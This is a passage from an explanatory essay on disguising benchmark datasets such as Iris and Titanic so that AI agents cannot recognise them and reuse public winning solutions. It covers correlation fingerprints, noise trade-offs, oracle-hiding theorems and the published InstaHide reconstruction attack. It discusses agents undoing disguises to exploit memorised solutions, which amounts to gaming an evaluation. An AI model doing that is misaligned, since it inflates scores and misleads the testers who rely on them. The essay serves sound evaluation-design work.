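If the tester keeps the titles in passengers' names, the recipe still works. Replacing each title with a code in a new column, such as t1 for "Mr." and t2 for "Master", also keeps the information, but it does part of the solver's work, because the main step in the recipe was noticing that names contain titles. Removing the titles makes the recipe unusable, but it also blocks an honest solver that has never seen the Titanic data and would have noticed the titles by itself.

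A milder version of the same problem occurs whenever a tester replaces column names with X1, X2 and X3. The values haven't changed, so a program can still learn everything it could before. But a person who doesn't know that X3 is age is less likely to try dividing it into children and adults.

### A fingerprint of Iris

Even when the solver has to undo the disguise, properties that survive it can help identify the original. Benchmark developers already find duplicate datasets by comparing fingerprints computed from the datasets' properties. *OmniTabBench* (2026), a large collection of tables for comparing prediction methods, computes a fingerprint from each table's numbers of rows and columns, sorted column names, and statistics of the values to be predicted. This can identify the same dataset under two titles, but it would miss a disguised copy, because renaming one column changes the fingerprint.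 A fingerprint for disguised data has to leave out the column names and allow for small differences.

The Iris dataset has a simple structure. It has 150 rows, four numeric columns and three classes of 50 flowers each. The four columns form six pairs, and each pair has a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two columns rise and fall together. Renaming, shuffling and standardizing don't change these correlations. Reversing a column's sign changes only the signs of its three correlations.

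Reversing the signs of some columns is a weak disguise. The product of the correlations among any three columns keeps its sign, because reversing one of those columns flips the sign of two of the three correlations. A solver could also try every possibility. Four columns have 24 possible orders and eight distinct patterns of reversed signs, and a computer can check all 192 combinations almost instantly.

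Noise does change the correlations. Suppose that a tester standardizes two columns, so that each has a variance of 1, and adds independent random noise with variance v to each. The noise doesn't change how the columns vary together on average, but it raises the variance of each column to 1 + v. The new correlation is therefore about

r / √((1 + v)(1 + v)) = r / (1 + v).

The table shows the result for the common copy of Iris in which the species have names like "Iris-setosa".

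| Pair of columns | No noise | v = 0.01 | v = 0.1 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length and sepal width | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Sepal length and petal length | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sepal length and petal width | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Sepal width and petal length | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.21 |
| Sepal width and petal width | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Petal length and petal width | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.48 |

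A variance of 0.01 barely changes the correlations. For comparison, another common copy of Iris has slightly different measurements for two flowers, which changes three of the six correlations by about 0.01. A variance of 1 halves all six correlations but keeps their ratios the same, so it doesn't fully hide the pattern. With only 150 rows, chance would also move each correlation by about 0.05 to 0.07, so the match would no longer be certain. It would still narrow the choice considerably when combined with the number of rows and the class sizes.

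The noise does more damage to the task. The harder part of the Iris problem is telling versicolor from virginica. The average petal lengths of these two species differ by 1.29 cm, and lengths within each species have a standard deviation of about 0.51 cm. If the lengths follow bell curves, a solver that uses only petal length and puts the threshold halfway between the averages will misclassify about 10% of these flowers. Noise with a variance of 0.01 raises this to about 12%, and noise with a variance of 1 raises it to 36%. So the smaller amount of noise fails to hide the dataset but already raises the error rate by more than a percentage point, which would be a large difference on many Kaggle leaderboards.

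Rotating the raw measurements removes the six correlations, but the dataset can still be identified by how its variance is distributed. The direction in which the flowers vary most accounts for 92% of the total variance, and the next two account for 5% and 2%. These shares are the same after any rotation.

An agent can calculate all of these numbers with a few lines of code, but it also needs something to compare them with. It might remember Iris's correlations, which many tutorials print. Even without internet access, it might also calculate them from the copy of Iris included in scikit-learn, a standard Python library for machine learning. Most Kaggle datasets aren't included in any software, so an offline agent would have to rely on what it remembers about them.

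### A solution that nobody can find

The weakness of the transfer argument is that it proves only that a solution exists. If finding U takes longer than solving the problem from scratch, a capable agent will do the latter, which is what the tester wanted. Gick and Holyoak's students remembered the general's plan but didn't apply it to the tumor, which shows that even a simple disguise can keep people from using a solution they remember.

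In the extreme case, a tester could encrypt the whole table with a secret key. Encryption is reversible, so the argument applies, and a solver with the key could decrypt the table and use the winning notebook. Without the key, no solver could in practice recover the table, but no solver could learn anything from it either, so the test would be useless.

Cryptographers have found a way around this for some purposes. In fully homomorphic encryption, a client encrypts data, a server computes on it without decrypting it, and the client decrypts the result. Craig Gentry showed in 2009 that this is possible for any ordinary computation, as *Complexity-theoretic limitations on blind delegated quantum computation* (Aaronson, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2017) explains. A solver could in principle train a model on an encrypted table this way. But it couldn't see the rows, and it would see its score only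 if the tester decrypted it, so it couldn't explore the data as an agent normally does. It could still run a standard recipe blindly, so the test would favor solvers that rely on standard recipes, which is the opposite of what the tester wants.

The objection is strongest between these extremes, where the solver can work with the data but would need a long search to find out where they came from. How long that search takes depends on the solver. A person would need an afternoon to try the 192 combinations for Iris, while an agent would need less than a second. The results on planning problems without names suggest that stronger models also need fewer cues, so a disguise that is hard to undo this year may be much easier to undo next year.

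An agent may also find the recipe without finding its source, by trying several familiar methods on part of the training data and keeping the one that scores best. If the winning recipe is among the first 20 it would try on any table, hiding the source adds at most 20 short experiments. It is then hard to tell whether the agent used a public solution or ordinary skill. This kind of search is much less likely to find an unusual recipe that depends on a fact about the original problem.

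### Hiding a problem from the party that solves it

Computer scientists have studied a stricter form of disguise since the 1980s. In *On Hiding Information from an Oracle* (1989), Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian consider a player A, who wants to know f(x) but lacks the computing power to find it, and a player B, who can compute f for any input. A wants to disguise x as another input y, get f(y) from B, and work out f(x) from the reply, without letting B infer x.

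This is possible for some problems. For example, the remainders of the powers of 2 after division by 11 run 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1 and then repeat. Suppose A wants to know which power gives 9. A picks a random number, say 7, and multiplies 9 by the seventh power, which is also 7. The product is 63, which leaves a remainder of 8, so A sends B the number 8. B answers that 8 is the third power, and A subtracts 7 from 3 to get −4, which is equivalent to 6 because the list repeats every ten steps. The sixth power is 9, as required. B learns nothing about the 9, because a different random number could have turned any other number on the list into 8.

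With small numbers, A could read the answer off the list, but nobody knows a fast ordinary method for finding it when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. The disguise works as well for those large numbers as for small ones.

Aaronson and colleagues restate the main theorem, a negative result, for functions with a yes-or-no answer. A must work in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. B has unlimited computing power and may learn only the length of x. If A can get the right answer under these conditions, then f belongs to the class NP/poly ∩ coNP/poly. For every function in this class, both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, given a limited amount of advice that depends only on the input's length.

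The hardest problems in the class NP, called NP-hard problems, almost certainly don't qualify. One example is finding the smallest decision tree that fits a table. If an NP-hard problem did qualify, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of complexity classes, would collapse to its third level, and most experts believe it doesn't collapse. According to *Universal blind quantum computation* (2008), the result holds even if A uses randomness and exchanges many messages with B.

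It would be easy to read too much into this theorem. It doesn't show that a tester can't hide a dataset from a language model, for three reasons:

- B has unlimited power, and the hiding must be perfect. Homomorphic encryption escapes the theorem because it only has to resist a server with limited power.
- A has to hide everything about x except its length. A tester only has to hide which public problem the data came from.
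- A needs the exact answer to a hard problem. A Kaggle entry only needs a good score, and the tester often knows the test answers already.

The theorem also doesn't say that every function in the class can be hidden.

The result changes if A can consult several parties that can't communicate with each other. Beaver and Feigenbaum proved that n + 1 such parties are enough to hide an input of length n for any function, as Fortnow and Szegedy recount in *On the Power of Two-Local Random Reductions*. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) allows the parties to agree on a strategy beforehand, much as several copies of one language model share the same training. This doesn't give testers a practical method, because each copy would see only a disguised fragment, and the test is supposed to measure how one agent handles a whole problem.

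The example with powers of 2 is more relevant to disguise than the theorem. There, A hides the input perfectly, but B still knows what kind of problem it is and can use any published method for it. Perfect hiding of this kind would stop a solver from looking up a stored answer, but not from using a published method to work it out.

### Hiding the training data

A more recent line of research deals directly with disguised datasets. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, ask whether an owner of private data can encode the examples, publish the encoded version, and let anyone train an accurate model on it without revealing the originals. They prove three limits on such encodings:

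| Assumption | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| The encoding supports better-than-chance learning of more than one possible labeling | Tell apart the encoded versions of two datasets that differ in a single example, slightly more often than by guessing |
| The same encoding supports many independent yes-or-no questions about the examples, and models can answer them from the encoded examples | Tell apart the encodings of two individual examples |
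| The encoding supports only one question | Tell apart two examples with the same answer, unless the encoding makes it possible to learn an almost perfect classifier |

The first limit is very general but weak. If an attacker must tell apart two datasets of n examples that differ in only one row, its guaranteed chance of being right is at most about 1/2 + 0.33/n, which is 50.2% for 150 rows. A solver trying to recognize a disguised problem has to distinguish, for example, Iris from Wine, which should be far easier.

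The second limit arises because the more a solver can learn from a disguised example, the better it can identify the example's source. Suppose that one model can classify encoded photographs by whether they show an animal, another by whether the scene is outdoors, and a third by whether the main object is red. Each answer reveals only a little, but enough answers together will distinguish almost any two photographs.

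The third limit has an exception when the owner has already solved the problem. The owner could then replace each example with its correct label, which would hide everything else about the example and still permit perfect accuracy. The exception doesn't apply where nobody can predict the labels almost perfectly, as with the Titanic's passengers.

None of these theorems shows that a solver can recover the original rows, and Carlini and colleagues state that their results don't rule out an encoding that prevents recovery. The attacker in the theorems also chooses the examples and can run the encoding procedure, while an agent normally sees only the tester's output. Still, the results suggest that a tester can't expect a dataset to both be useful for learning and reveal nothing about its origin.

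To show that recovery is possible in one case, the team attacked InstaHide, an image-encoding method that had won a research prize. InstaHide blends two private images with several public ones, using random weights, then randomly flips the signs of pixels. Its developers had published 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones and challenged others to recover the originals.

The attack had three stages:

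1. Ignore the sign of every pixel, which cancels the random flips.
2. Group the encoded images that share an original. A neural network trained for this judged 91% of pairs correctly, and 96% when it could compare an image with four others from the same group.
3. Solve a system of equations for the 100 originals, treating the public images as noise.

The attack on InstaHide took less than an hour and produced recognizable versions of all 100 images. Blending in more images made the attack stronger. The attack worked partly because InstaHide had encoded each image 50 times. The team also found a way to recover an image from a single encoding, but this method requires the public images.

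A tester who releases several disguised copies of one dataset runs a similar risk. If each copy has fresh noise with variance v, averaging k matching copies reduces the noise variance to v/k. With a variance of 1, averaging 50 copies reduces it to 0.02, and the correlations in Iris return almost to their original values. Generating the noise once and reusing it is safer.

### Concealment and comparable scores

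Carlini and colleagues describe three simple encodings. The first leaves the data unchanged, which preserves accuracy but hides nothing. The second replaces everything with a blank, which hides all the data and makes learning impossible. The third adds noise, which hides some of the data and loses some accuracy. Because of the transfer argument, a tester can't avoid this trade-off between hiding the data and preserving accuracy by finding a cleverer reversible disguise.

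An irreversible change can lower the best possible score but can't raise it, because anyone with the original data could make the same change and then use the best solution to the disguised problem. The tester usually doesn't know how much the change lowers the best score, if at all.

| Change | Can a solver undo it? | Effect on a known solution | Human results as a yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the columns | Yes, by identifying each column | Works after translation | Valid, though people knew what the columns meant |
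| Standardize the numbers | Yes, with two known rows | Often works without undoing | Valid, with the same reservation |
| Rotate the columns | Yes, with as many known rows as columns | Trees do worse until the solver undoes it | Valid in principle, misleading in practice |
| Remove the titles from names | No | Loses one useful feature | Too high by an unknown amount |
| Add noise with a variance of 0.01 | No | Works slightly less well | Too high, possibly by many places |
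| Add noise with a variance of 1 | No | Works much less well | Useless |

The disguises in the first three rows keep the human results valid for comparison but leave the solution usable. Those in the last three make the solution less usable, but they also make the human results less comparable, to varying degrees. If an agent scored 76% on a Titanic table with added noise and no passenger titles, the result would be mediocre on the original leaderboard but might be close to the best anyone could do with the altered data.

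A tester can partly replace the original leaderboard, whose scores no longer apply, by running public notebooks on the altered table. If notebooks that scored 80% on the original table score 74% on the altered one, an agent's 76% looks much better than it did against the original scores. This comparison would somewhat favor the agent, because the people who wrote the notebooks tuned them to the original data and might have chosen different methods for the altered version. It also can't recreate the full leaderboard, because it includes only people who published their code.
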